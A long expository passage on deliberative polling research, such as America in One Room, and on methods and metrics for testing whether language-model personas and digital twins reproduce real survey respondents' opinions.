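The control group was not fully comparable to the deliberators, though. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), an entry in a public database of participation projects, the researchers randomly assigned people to the control group or to the group they would invite. Of the 2,741 people in the second group who completed the first survey, only 526 went to Dallas. The deliberators had therefore agreed to spend a weekend on politics, which nobody had asked the control group to do. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that, at the start,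 the control group had 11 percentage points more people with no education beyond high school, 9 points more homeowners, and somewhat more conservative views than the deliberators.

Subtracting the control group's change accounts for differences in where people started, but not for the possibility that people who accept such an invitation are more willing to change their minds. The shifts are therefore good evidence of how deliberation changes the views of people who will attend, but weaker evidence for everyone else, including absent constituents.

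### What was left ten months later

The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020. They scored each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but was back up to 4.01 by July. On foreign policy it fell from 3.87 to 2.87, then rose to 3.71. On the economy participants moved to the right, from 4.26 to 4.79, then back to 4.34. Most of each shift had disappeared by July, and the rest appeared to disappear once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group.

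Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for consulting the public, because a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable, but it means that a considered opinion belongs to a particular time. A proxy that matches what the Dallas participants thought on the Sunday will be wrong about what the same people thought the following summer, so its operator has to say which of the two it is meant to forecast.

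A difference in voting intentions apparently did last. In October 2020, 59.5% of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, against 44.6% and 40.8% in the control group. The researchers attributed this to a "civic awakening", because participants followed the campaign more closely afterwards and more of them thought their opinions were worth listening to. They also checked whether dropouts or views of the pandemic could explain the gap, and concluded that they could not. But the participants had started out further to the left and had chosen to come, so the weekend may not have caused the whole gap. Oddly, policy views mostly returned to where they began while voting intentions stayed far apart, so forecasting one would not have been enough for a proxy to forecast the other.

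### Averages can hide who moved

In the bus example, the totals did not show how many workers had moved each way. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) study such individual movements in *Beyond Polarization*, which covers online deliberative polls run with Meta, the owner of Facebook. The 2022 event, on bullying and safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants from 32 countries. The 2023 event, on AI chatbots, had 1,529 participants. Each had a control group of more than a thousand people.

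Their measure of reordering, Kendall's τ, takes every possible pair of people and checks whether the one who gave the higher rating before deliberation also gave the higher rating afterwards:

τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) / all pairs

Suppose three nurses rate the main line 2, 5 and 8. If they finish at 3, 6 and 9, their order is unchanged and τ is 1. If they finish at 6, 3 and 9, the average and spread are the same, but the first two nurses have changed places. One of the three pairs has swapped order, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

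In the 2022 event, the median τ across questions was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group. In 2023 the figures were 0.327 and 0.385. Participants' order changed more than the control group's on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people reconsidered their positions rather than all shifting in the same direction. They may be right, but τ would also fall if people answered less carefully at the end of a long event.

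The control group's figures matter more for testing a proxy. This group did not deliberate, yet its τ was 0.296, which means that about 65% of pairs kept their order and 35% swapped. After deliberation, about 62% of pairs kept their order. So most of the reordering comes from people answering differently when asked again, and deliberation adds a little. The topics may partly explain this, since few people have firm views on how to moderate a virtual world. A digital twin predicting each person's ranking would face this instability even if nobody deliberated.

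In the 2022 control group, answers drew closer together on 69 of the 71 questions. Participants' answers drew closer on 43 and spread out on 28. In 2023, they spread out on only 4 of 44. Simulated discussions would therefore be unrealistic if they always brought people closer together or always moved them further apart.

The third measure tracks movement away from the extremes. It is the correlation between people's starting positions and their changes, with the sign reversed, so it is high when people who started high come down and people who started low go up. In 2022 participants scored 0.591 and the control group 0.582; in 2023 the scores were 0.564 and 0.526. Two sets of random answers would score about 0.71, because anyone who gives a very high answer the first time will probably give a lower one the second time. Without a control group, a researcher could have credited deliberation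 with a lot of moderation that happens whenever people answer twice.

### What changes people's minds

Learning facts, thinking alone, hearing arguments and wanting to fit in could each produce such changes. What a proxy has to do depends on which of these causes them. If learning facts is enough, a model that reads the briefing booklet might forecast the result. If it matters who argues with whom, the model also has to predict roughly how the conversation would go.

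Some evidence suggests that facts and private thought change people's views. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied an Australian citizens' jury on what to do about the Bloomfield Track, a road through the rainforest of Far North Queensland. They found that jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion, which fits Goodin's view that much of deliberation happens in people's heads. Niemeyer and Blamey (2005) describe the same jury in *Deliberation in the Wilderness*. In three citizens' juries on wind farms, jurors answered questionnaires at the start and after the information, reflection and discussion phases, and the information phase consistently had the most influence.

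But these juries also received the information before the discussion. Jurors who had already changed their minds had less reason to do so again, so the order might explain part of the result.

Farrar and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, dealt with the problem of order by running an experiment inside a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed two local issues, airport expansion and the sharing of tax revenue between towns, and the researchers randomly assigned which issue each group discussed first. Halfway through, they could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had only had the chance to prepare for it. Discussion had a clear effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about before, and less effect on opinions about the airport, already a familiar dispute. Fishkin and colleagues cite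 this experiment as evidence that people who only receive information change their opinions little or not at all.

This seems to contradict the findings from the juries, but "information" may mean different things in the two settings. Jurors sit through presentations and have to pay attention, whereas participants in a deliberative poll get a booklet at home and may not open it. If so, giving people the booklet matters less than getting them to think about its contents, which the prospect of a discussion with strangers could do.

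*The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) analyzes the discussions in an online deliberative poll held before the 2004 American primaries, in which 264 people in 15 groups talked by voice about Iraq, trade and the economy. Coders recorded who addressed whom and how well speakers justified their points. About 89% of the statements aimed at a particular person came with some justification, compared with 69% of those aimed at the whole group.

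These personal arguments predicted opinion change better than anything else Westwood tested. On all four issues in the main analysis, each justified statement from a more liberal participant was associated with a liberal shift in the listener of 0.21 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative participants were associated with smaller conservative shifts on three of the four issues. Gains in factual knowledge predicted almost no opinion change. Westwood points out that these were well-known national issues, whereas many deliberative polls deal with obscure ones that people start out knowing little about, so learning may matter more there. The arguments also weren't assigned at random, and a participant who sounds undecided may both attract more arguments and be more likely to change her mind.

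Goyal and colleagues found a related pattern in a 2021 event with students from 38 American colleges and universities. They had a language model rate 6,232 statements for their support of the proposal under discussion, on a scale from 0 to 2. Where the average statement in a room was half a point more supportive, opinion in that room moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on the 0–10 scale. The link was still strong, though a little weaker, among those who had said nothing on the topic. It was stronger where speakers backed up their points with examples or anecdotes, whereas new ideas made no detectable difference. This event had no control group, and the briefing may have persuaded some people before they spoke, in which case their statements were partly a result of the change in opinion.

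These studies do not identify a single cause of the changes in opinion. But different groups heard different arguments, and their opinions changed by different amounts, so it is risky to assume that a model can predict people's considered views without accounting for their discussion.

### Pressure in small groups

Social pressure is the most awkward of the possible causes, because opinions that people adopt to fit in are hardly considered ones. Cass Sunstein's *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* warned about group polarization, in which people who talk to each other end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Critics of deliberation also worry about homogenization, where members of a group end up giving the same answer, and domination, where the group moves towards the views of its more privileged members.

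Records from 21 deliberative polls, most of them in Britain and the United States, make it possible to look for all three. They cover 372 small groups and 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue:

- Members' answers became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation within a group fell by 0.013 on average.
- The group's average moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4% of cases, so moderation was a little more common than polarization.
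- The group moved towards the initial views of its men, its better-educated members or its richer members in slightly under half of cases.

This was not because nobody moved. The average person's answer changed by about a fifth of the scale.

The design of a deliberative poll probably explains much of this. Participants fill in confidential questionnaires, nobody asks them to reach a consensus, and moderators try to cover the arguments on both sides. The results might be quite different for a jury that has to agree on a verdict. The averages are also a poor guide to any particular group. Groups polarized in almost half of the cases, and those cases offset the others in the averages. An operator who compares a proxy with a single discussion group could easily pick one that polarized.

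The Dallas figures show that parties shift differently, but it is harder to establish whether minorities shift differently from majorities. In the 21 polls, privileged and less privileged participants moved towards each other, and the privileged moved slightly further when privilege was measured by gender, education or income separately. Lindell cites studies in which people with less knowledge changed their opinions more. The evidence is mixed for people whose views put them in a minority within their own group. Westwood found that those who started further from the group's median moved in a conservative direction on two issues and in no clear direction on two others.

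A national deliberative poll can't supply the considered opinion of a small minority such as night-shift workers. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 523 people contains about 26 of its members, and the margin of error on their level of support is about 19 percentage points either way. Discussion groups of 13 would contain fewer than one of them on average. A night-shift nurse would usually be the only night worker at her table, so she could explain her situation to the others but would not hear from the warehouse staff about the walk from the last stop. She might reach a different conclusion if she deliberated with other night workers. To learn the minority's considered opinion, somebody has to recruit enough of its members and decide whether they should deliberate together, with everyone else, or both.

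### Estimating informed opinion from a survey

Flying 500 people to a hotel is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to learn what people would think if they knew more. One is to estimate it from an ordinary survey that also tests people's knowledge. In simplified form, the researcher fits an equation such as

y<sub>i</sub> = a + b·x<sub>i</sub> + k<sub>i</sub>(c + d·x<sub>i</sub>)

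where y<sub>i</sub> is person *i*'s opinion, x<sub>i</sub> stands for background characteristics such as age, income and occupation, and k<sub>i</sub> is knowledge, from 0 to 1. The last term lets knowledge go with different opinions in different kinds of people. The researcher then sets k<sub>i</sub> to 1 for everybody and recalculates the average. In effect, each badly informed nurse gets the opinion of a well-informed nurse of similar age and income.

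Larry Bartels's *Uninformed Votes* (1996) applied a method of this kind to six American presidential elections. It estimated that sitting presidents did about five percentage points better than they would have done with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates nearly two points better. Scott Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) applied the approach to policy questions and found that an informed public would often answer them differently from the actual public.

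The method is cheap, and anyone with the data can repeat it. But nurses who follow politics may differ from nurses who don't in ways the survey didn't measure, and teaching the second group some facts would not remove those differences. Westwood's results add to this doubt, since the people who learned most were not the ones whose opinions changed most. The estimate also leaves out discussion, which is how the hospital staff learned about the walk to the warehouses. It is therefore closer to the current opinion of people who know a lot than to considered opinion.

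### Talking to a chatbot instead of a panel

Another possible shortcut is to have real people discuss the issue with a language model. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) did this to find out whether chatbots influence their users for good or ill, and proposed deliberative polls as the standard of good influence. The experiment also shows how far a ten-minute chat can substitute for a weekend of deliberation.

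The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and used 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including America in One Room. Each person rated the proposals on one topic, talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and then rated the proposals again. Three quarters were assigned to discuss the topic, and the rest to discuss travel. The researchers gave the models almost no instructions about how to behave, except not to reveal their own names.

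Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain support in the chats too. The association was statistically significant for the questions on American politics (p = 0.02) and on AI chatbots (p = 0.01). The people who talked about travel showed no sign of it, but that group was only a third as large, so a weak association would have been harder to detect. The six models had very similar effects, even though users liked some much more than others.

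The chats did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. In the original polls, the average gap between the parties on these questions shrank by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale. In the chats it grew by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. The overall spread of opinion fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 in the chats, though the rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that people talking to a chatbot don't meet anyone from the other party.

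An organiser could use such chats to get an early idea of which proposals will gain or lose support. However, a significant association means only that the ups and downs tended to match, and a forecast can get those right while being far off on the size of each shift. The failure on party differences is more serious for anyone building a proxy for a group, because it suggests that chats can move the overall average in roughly the right direction while misrepresenting how subgroups move. Hewitt and colleagues also left out immigration, which had produced some of the largest shifts in Dallas, because the relevant facts had changed too much since the original poll.

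### What a second panel would probably show

We can estimate what would have happened if the organisers of America in One Room had invited another 523 people the following weekend, with the same booklet and the same experts.

Chance alone would make the two panels differ. If about 50% of people support a proposal, two random samples of 523 people will usually differ by less than 6 percentage points. The people in a room also influence one another, which makes each panel less informative than its size suggests. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in a room and ρ measures how alike their answers are. With 13 people per room and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.6, which widens the margin from 6 points to nearly 8. For the 120 or so Republicans, the margin is about 13 points even without the correction.

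A second panel would therefore almost certainly have shown the largest shifts again. The 41-point fall among Democrats is far outside these margins, though it might well have been smaller the second time, because the most extreme of 47 results is usually partly due to luck. Small shifts are less certain to recur. Participants' average score on the environment moved by only 0.13 points, and a second panel could easily have shown no movement.

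Some evidence suggests that large shifts in opinion go in the same direction when deliberation is repeated. Fishkin's *When the People Speak* describes a series of deliberative polls that Texas electricity companies held with their customers in the late 1990s. The polls dealt with similar choices, and customers became more willing to pay extra for renewable energy. Smaller panels seem less dependable. In the three juries on wind farms, who was on the jury affected both how far opinions moved and in which direction.

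All of this assumes the same booklet and experts. Other materials could change the result by more than the sampling error, and the only way to find out how much is to try them. Researchers can still measure part of the uncertainty from a single event. America in One Room had about 40 discussion groups, so they could divide these at random into two sets of 20 and compare the results. Because each half is smaller than a full panel, chance makes the halves differ about 1.4 times (√2) as much as two full panels would. Researchers can correct for this by repeating the split many times and dividing the typical difference by 1.4. The result still leaves out anything that varies from one event to the next, since both halves heard the same experts.

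These margins limit how closely a proxy can be expected to match a panel. Even a perfect forecast of what the whole public would conclude would often miss the result of a single panel of this size by several points, and ordinarily by up to about 5, because the panel's own result is slightly off by chance. An operator who demands a closer match is asking the proxy to reproduce that chance error. If a proxy does come much closer on question after question, the most likely explanation is that its training data included the published results.

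## Testing a proxy against current opinion

A second deliberative poll is expensive, but anyone who can reach the night-shift workers can run a second survey. It therefore makes sense to test a proxy against current opinion first, even if the proxy is meant to forecast considered opinion. A model that misjudges what the workers think before they deliberate can predict what they will think afterwards only by luck.

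The basic test has four steps:

1. Survey real members of the group and keep some or all of their answers from the model. These are the held-out answers.
2. Build the proxy, then fix its prompt, settings and model version.
3. Put the same questions to the proxy, with the same wording and the same options.
4. Compare the two sets of answers, and score a few simple guessing rules in the same way.

For a group persona, the operator can hold out the whole survey for testing, because the persona needs only a description of the group. For a digital twin of one nurse, the builder gives the model some of her answers and holds out the rest. A nurse with a delegated agent can answer new questions herself before she sees the agent's answers, so that they don't influence hers.

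A model's training data may include the results of a published survey even when the prompt leaves them out. The safest test therefore uses questions that nobody has asked before, or an event that has not happened yet. Keeping the model version fixed also matters. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, got different results from the same prompt over three months.

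A proxy that gives stable answers may still be wrong. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog post, describes an experiment in which Steffen Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They compared 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini with three samples of real people. The synthetic samples came to match one another more closely than they matched the human samples.

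A survey has sampling error, just as a deliberative panel does. If 70 of 100 randomly chosen workers want the main line, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so a proxy's estimate of 64% may be right.

### Scoring the group's totals

Suppose 50% of the workers want to pay for the buses through fares, 30% through council tax and 20% through parking charges. The proxy's figures are 60%, 30% and 10%. The usual score is the mean absolute error of the group shares, which averages the gaps between the real share p<sub>k</sub> and the proxy's share q<sub>k</sub> over all K options:

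mean absolute error = (1/K) Σ |p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>|

Here it is (10 + 0 + 10)/3, or about 6.7 points. Adding options that hardly anybody chooses would lower the figure, so it can mislead when one survey offers two options per question and another offers six. The total variation distance does not have this problem:

total variation distance = ½ Σ |p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>|

This is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, which is 10% in the example.

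Neither score takes account of how far apart two answers are. On a five-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", moving 10% of the workers from "oppose" to "strongly oppose" is a small mistake, and moving them there from "strongly support" is a large one. The total variation distance is 10% both times. The Wasserstein distance also counts the steps:

Wasserstein distance = Σ |P<sub>j</sub> − Q<sub>j</sub>|

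P<sub>j</sub> is the real share of people at or below step *j*, and Q<sub>j</sub> is the predicted share. The small mistake scores 0.1 steps per person, and the large one scores 0.4.

A proxy can also get the average right while making everyone too similar. The variance ratio detects this by comparing the spread of the answers, usually as standard deviations:

variance ratio = s<sub>proxy</sub> / s<sub>human</sub>

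If three nurses rate the main line 2, 5 and 8 and the proxy predicts 4, 5 and 6, both averages are 5, but the standard deviation is 3 for the nurses and 1 for the proxy, a ratio of 0.33. A ratio well below 1 is a sign of flattening, where a proxy's answers for the members of a group are more similar than the members' own answers.

### Right totals, wrong people

A proxy could score perfectly on all of these measures and still be wrong about most individuals. The table shows how this could happen with 100 night-shift workers, if each had a digital twin.

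| | Twin chooses main line | Twin chooses minibuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker wants main line** | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| **Worker wants minibuses** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The totals match, yet 60 of the 100 twins give the wrong answer, including the twins of all 30 workers who want minibuses. Assigning 70 main-line and 30 minibus answers at random would get 58 right on average, and answering "main line" for everybody would get 70 right.

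Individual accuracy counts the matches:

individual accuracy = correct answers / all answers

For ratings, researchers often give partial credit, using 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. If a nurse rates the main line 7 on a 0–10 scale and the nurse's twin rates it 4, the pair contributes 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. High scores are easy to get with this method. If people's answers are spread evenly over the scale, a rule that always picks the midpoint, and so uses no information about the respondents, scores 0.75.

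Correlation, another way to score a set of twins, measures whether the twins of people who give higher ratings also give higher ratings. Suppose two nurses rate the main line 4 and 8. If their twins both answer 6, each twin is off by two points. If the twins answer 6 and 10, they are no more accurate, since each is still off by two points, but they show which nurse is keener.

People do not always repeat their own answers, so perfect accuracy is too much to ask. The test-retest ceiling is how often they do so when someone surveys them again a week or two later, and researchers often divide by it:

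relative accuracy = proxy's accuracy / test-retest accuracy

If the workers repeat 85% of their answers and the proxy gets 75% right, its relative accuracy is 88%. That sounds excellent until one does the same sum for the rule that always answers "main line", which gets 70% right and so has a relative accuracy of 82%. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between the simple rule and the ceiling the proxy has covered:

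skill = (proxy − simple rule) / (ceiling − simple rule)

This gives (75 − 70)/(85 − 70), or 33%.

The ceiling is a fair standard, but a proxy can exceed it. Suppose a cleaner is slightly undecided and picks the main line 80% of the time she is asked. Any two of her answers will agree 68% of the time, which sets the ceiling, but an AI twin that always picks the main line will agree with her 80% of the time.

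### The early successes

Argyle and colleagues (2023) coined the term "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote short first-person descriptions of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had GPT-3 complete each description with a vote for president. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a 90% match between GPT-3's answers and the respondents' real votes.

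*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects that Argyle's team compared only overall patterns. This is true of a later experiment in the Argyle paper, which used 11 of a person's answers to predict a twelfth, but the vote experiment did compare individuals. The vote experiment's weakness is that the descriptions given to GPT-3 included party identification. Around nine in ten Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so predicting that everyone votes for their own party would be about as accurate as GPT-3 was.

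*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) gave the model much more information about each person. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer as that person's digital twin. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a broad survey of American attitudes, and retook it two weeks later. The twins matched about 69% of the participants' answers, and the participants matched 81% of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the twins a relative accuracy of 85%. Twins given only demographic data had a relative accuracy of about 71%, so the interviews seem to have helped a good deal.

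Another team released Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. AI twins built from the data predicted participants' held-out answers with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the rate at which participants repeated their own answers when asked again.

These good results explain much of the enthusiasm for digital twins. But Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that both projects tested twins mainly on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data. It is also unclear how much the two-hour interviews overlapped with the survey questions. If a nurse told the interviewer that she goes to church every Sunday, her twin can repeat this when asked how often she attends religious services. And the first test of Twin-2K-500 did not compare the twins with personas that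 had only demographic data.

### New questions for the same people

Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the Twin-2K-500 participants, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. Each participant had a digital twin, a copy of GPT-4.1 with the person's 500 or so earlier answers in its prompt. The researchers compared the participants' answers with their twins' on 164 preregistered outcomes. They also tested a demographic persona with 14 facts about the person, an "empty" persona with no personal information, and random answers.

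| | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Full twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic persona | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy column gives partial credit, which is why random answers score so well. The full twins were not significantly more accurate than the demographic personas, and they beat a model that knew nothing about the person by only 0.014. The earlier Twin-2K-500 results imply a test-retest ceiling of about 0.82. If the ceiling was similar for the new questions, giving the model 500 of a person's answers closed only about a sixth of the gap between the generic model's accuracy and that ceiling.

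The correlations are more favorable to the twins, since they show that the personal data helped to tell people apart, but 0.197 is still low. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. A persona can score well on the first method using only general knowledge about a group. For example, nearly all night-shift workers want well-lit stops and few want higher fares, so a persona that gives those answers will correlate with most workers across the two questions, even if it can't distinguish the nurse from the cleaner.

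The twins were also too alike. Their answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The personal data had moved them away from the generic model, but on average their answers were still closer to the empty persona's than to those of the people they were supposed to represent.

Errors in the group averages were substantial, though smaller than a critic might expect. The twins' average differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues compare this with the error from surveying about ten people, though a direct comparison of average errors gives closer to five. A town wanting a rough idea of what its night-shift workers think could therefore do as well by phoning ten of them at random, at least if its questions are as unfamiliar to the model as these were.

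Some of the errors had a consistent direction. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people, less objection to algorithmic hiring and more willingness to pay taxes for health care than their human counterparts' answers did. The twins also tended to be right where people were wrong on questions with correct answers. Current opinion includes people's mistakes, so a twin that draws on planning documents showing that the money covers only one scheme may misreport the views of night-shift workers who don't know this.

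A model can seem more accurate than it is when it is tested on material from its training data. For example, people tend to stick with whichever option is already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but none in a new one, probably because the model's training data included accounts of the classic experiment.

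These results come mostly from GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the best available models. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall. Current models are stronger than all of these, so the exact scores will go out of date, but better reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at reproducing people's mistakes.

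### What polling organisations found

Verasight has run a series of tests of synthetic respondents, with mixed results. The company sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in synthetic respondents failing. The first test gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of 1,500 real respondents. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports that the model's estimate of approval for President Trump was off by only about four points. But it labeled about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him. On a new question about local zoning rules, it was wrong about which side was more popular and produced almost no "don't know" answers. *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, by Morris, reports average errors ranging from 4 to 23 points, depending on the model.

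By 2026 the company had built a much more elaborate system. It drew 1,000 people's profiles from census data, used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate their political attitudes, and asked GPT-5.4 how likely each of them was to give each answer. The mean absolute error was 2.1 points on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. Repeated polls of 1,000 real people would differ by nearly as much, so the synthetic poll was about as good as a real one on these questions, which pollsters have asked thousands of times.

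The error averaged 6.6 points over all 16 questions. It was 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC, 11.0 on the federal budget and 12.8 on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, which took place after the model's training. Using 5,000 simulated people instead of 500 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces random error, and most of this error came from the model.

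The results were worse outside politics. In an earlier Verasight test with GPT-5.2, the mean absolute error was 14.5 points across 52 questions with 305 options in total. Because each question had about six options, this error adds up to a total variation distance of roughly 43%, which means that about four in ten of the synthetic answers would have had to change to match the real distribution.

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published a comparison of synthetic surveys with high-quality opinion polls. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concludes that surveys using digital twins give a poor picture of public opinion, with some of the largest errors for Republicans and Black adults. According to a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, synthetic respondents also exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and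 make some answers look nearly universal.

Verasight's 2026 system made the opposite mistake with parties, putting Republicans too far to the left and Democrats too far to the right. The average errors were 11.7 points for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats, and they partly cancelled out in the national figures.

Some of this disagreement may come from how operators ask for answers. Suppose 60% of older night-shift workers and 40% of younger ones want the main line. A model that gives each persona its group's most likely answer will report 100% and 0%, which exaggerates the difference. A model that gives a probability for each persona and hedges towards the middle might report 55% and 45%, which understates it. Verasight's first system asked for a predicted answer and exaggerated both sides of the zoning question, while its newer one asked for probabilities. Nobody has shown that this explains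 Pew's result, but an operator can easily try both methods and compare the results with real answers.

### Forecasting an election that has not happened

Verasight's Senate test avoided the problem of leaked answers. Five weeks before the November 2026 elections, the company finalized its synthetic forecasts for 14 competitive races. It created 1,000 personas for each state, adjusted this synthetic population to match the 2024 election result and recent party identification figures, and asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. It then compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day.

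| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error, which squares the errors before averaging them, giving large misses extra weight. It measures error in the margin between the two parties, so it is about twice the error in either party's share of their combined vote.

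The polls did better on every line, but not by a wide margin. Polls in general had a mediocre year. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that they got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Much of the gap between the two methods comes from the synthetic forecasts' stronger Republican lean. Removing each method's average lean leaves an error of about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and about 5.1 for the polls (√(6.4² − 3.8²)). With only 14 races, the remaining difference could well be luck. But a forecaster can't remove a lean before knowing the result, so a user of the synthetic forecasts would have got the full 8.3-point error.

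In the same comparison, the synthetic samples mostly got the direction of the differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79 against subgroup estimates from a CNN poll of voters, but made the differences too small. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose votes are hard to predict from a party label. Most people's opinions about buses are probably hard to predict from one too.

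American elections are among the easiest subjects for a silicon sample. The two options are the same in every state, voters mostly follow their party, and the model's training data contains a great deal about both options. A silicon sample has none of these advantages when predicting what night-shift workers think of a bus route.

### Combinations of answers

Assemblies usually want a group's answers to several questions at once, and a proxy can get each answer right but combine them wrongly. Suppose half the night-shift workers want the main line, paid for through fares, and the other half want minibuses, paid for through council tax. A synthetic sample that mixes these answers at random will match the total for each question. But half of its members will hold a combination that no real worker holds, such as minibuses paid for through fares, and the town might design a compromise to suit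 these invented members.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure for this problem, the respondent coverage gap. It treats each person's full set of answers as a point and looks for the nearest synthetic person:

1. For every real respondent, find the distance to the most similar synthetic respondent. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, which describes the people whom the synthetic sample covers badly.
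2. Do the same with the most similar other real respondent.
3. Divide the first number by the second.

A result near 1 means the synthetic sample resembles the people about as well as another sample of real people would. A higher result means some of the people have no one similar to them in the synthetic sample.

In the test, six language models answered 100 questions from each of two American surveys, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each model received a description such as "female, aged 30 to 39" and answered the questions one at a time, with up to three of the same synthetic person's earlier answers in the prompt. One comparison method draws each answer independently from the real totals, as in the bus example. Another, the Gaussian copula, also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated.

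| | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Same models, totals corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

In the main test, every model did worse than drawing each answer independently, a method that doesn't try to create coherent people. Correcting the models' totals to match the real ones put them slightly ahead of this method, so the models had learned something about which opinions go together, but none of them beat the copula.

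Kumagae and Kaneko acknowledge that the statistical methods had an unfair advantage because they used real answers from the people in the test. The main test also used small or inexpensive models with little or no reasoning. Some models matched or beat the independent method when they were larger, reasoned more or had a full record of earlier answers, but none beat the copula. An operator who used only an ordinary score for each question would have missed the problem.

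Some models, such as Llama 3.3, stayed close to typical people and left out unusual ones. Others generated people unlike anyone in the survey. The first failure is harder to notice because every synthetic worker sounds believable.

### How much the model knows about the person

A persona based only on a worker's age, sex and job contains little information about their views. The evidence suggests that adding more information helps only if it is relevant.

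Ku and colleagues tested this with a post-election survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan. Three openly available models received each person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then predicted the answers to 14 others. The researchers chose the 14 in advance, and each had at least one related question among the 28. For example, to predict how much someone trusted political parties, the model could use their reported trust in other institutions.

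| Method | Exact answers right |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 46.6% |
| Statistical model, demographics only | 47.0% |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5) | 52.1% |
| Random forest, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% |

The random forest, a standard machine-learning method, learned from the complete answers of about 960 other people in the survey. The language models had no such examples, and Ku and colleagues find it notable that the best of them reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy. That is fair, but the prompt also told the models how the population had answered, so they could have scored close to 46.6% by copying the most common answer. The best model covered 5.5 of the 11.7 points between 46.6% and the random forest's accuracy, or about 47%.

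Demographics alone were almost useless. Most of the improvement seems to have come from adding the 28 answers, though the random forest is also a more flexible method than the one used with demographics alone. Accuracy also depended heavily on the topic. The language models averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare, slightly better than the random forest, because party loyalty largely determines the answer. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, their accuracy was 23%, compared with 56% for the random forest.

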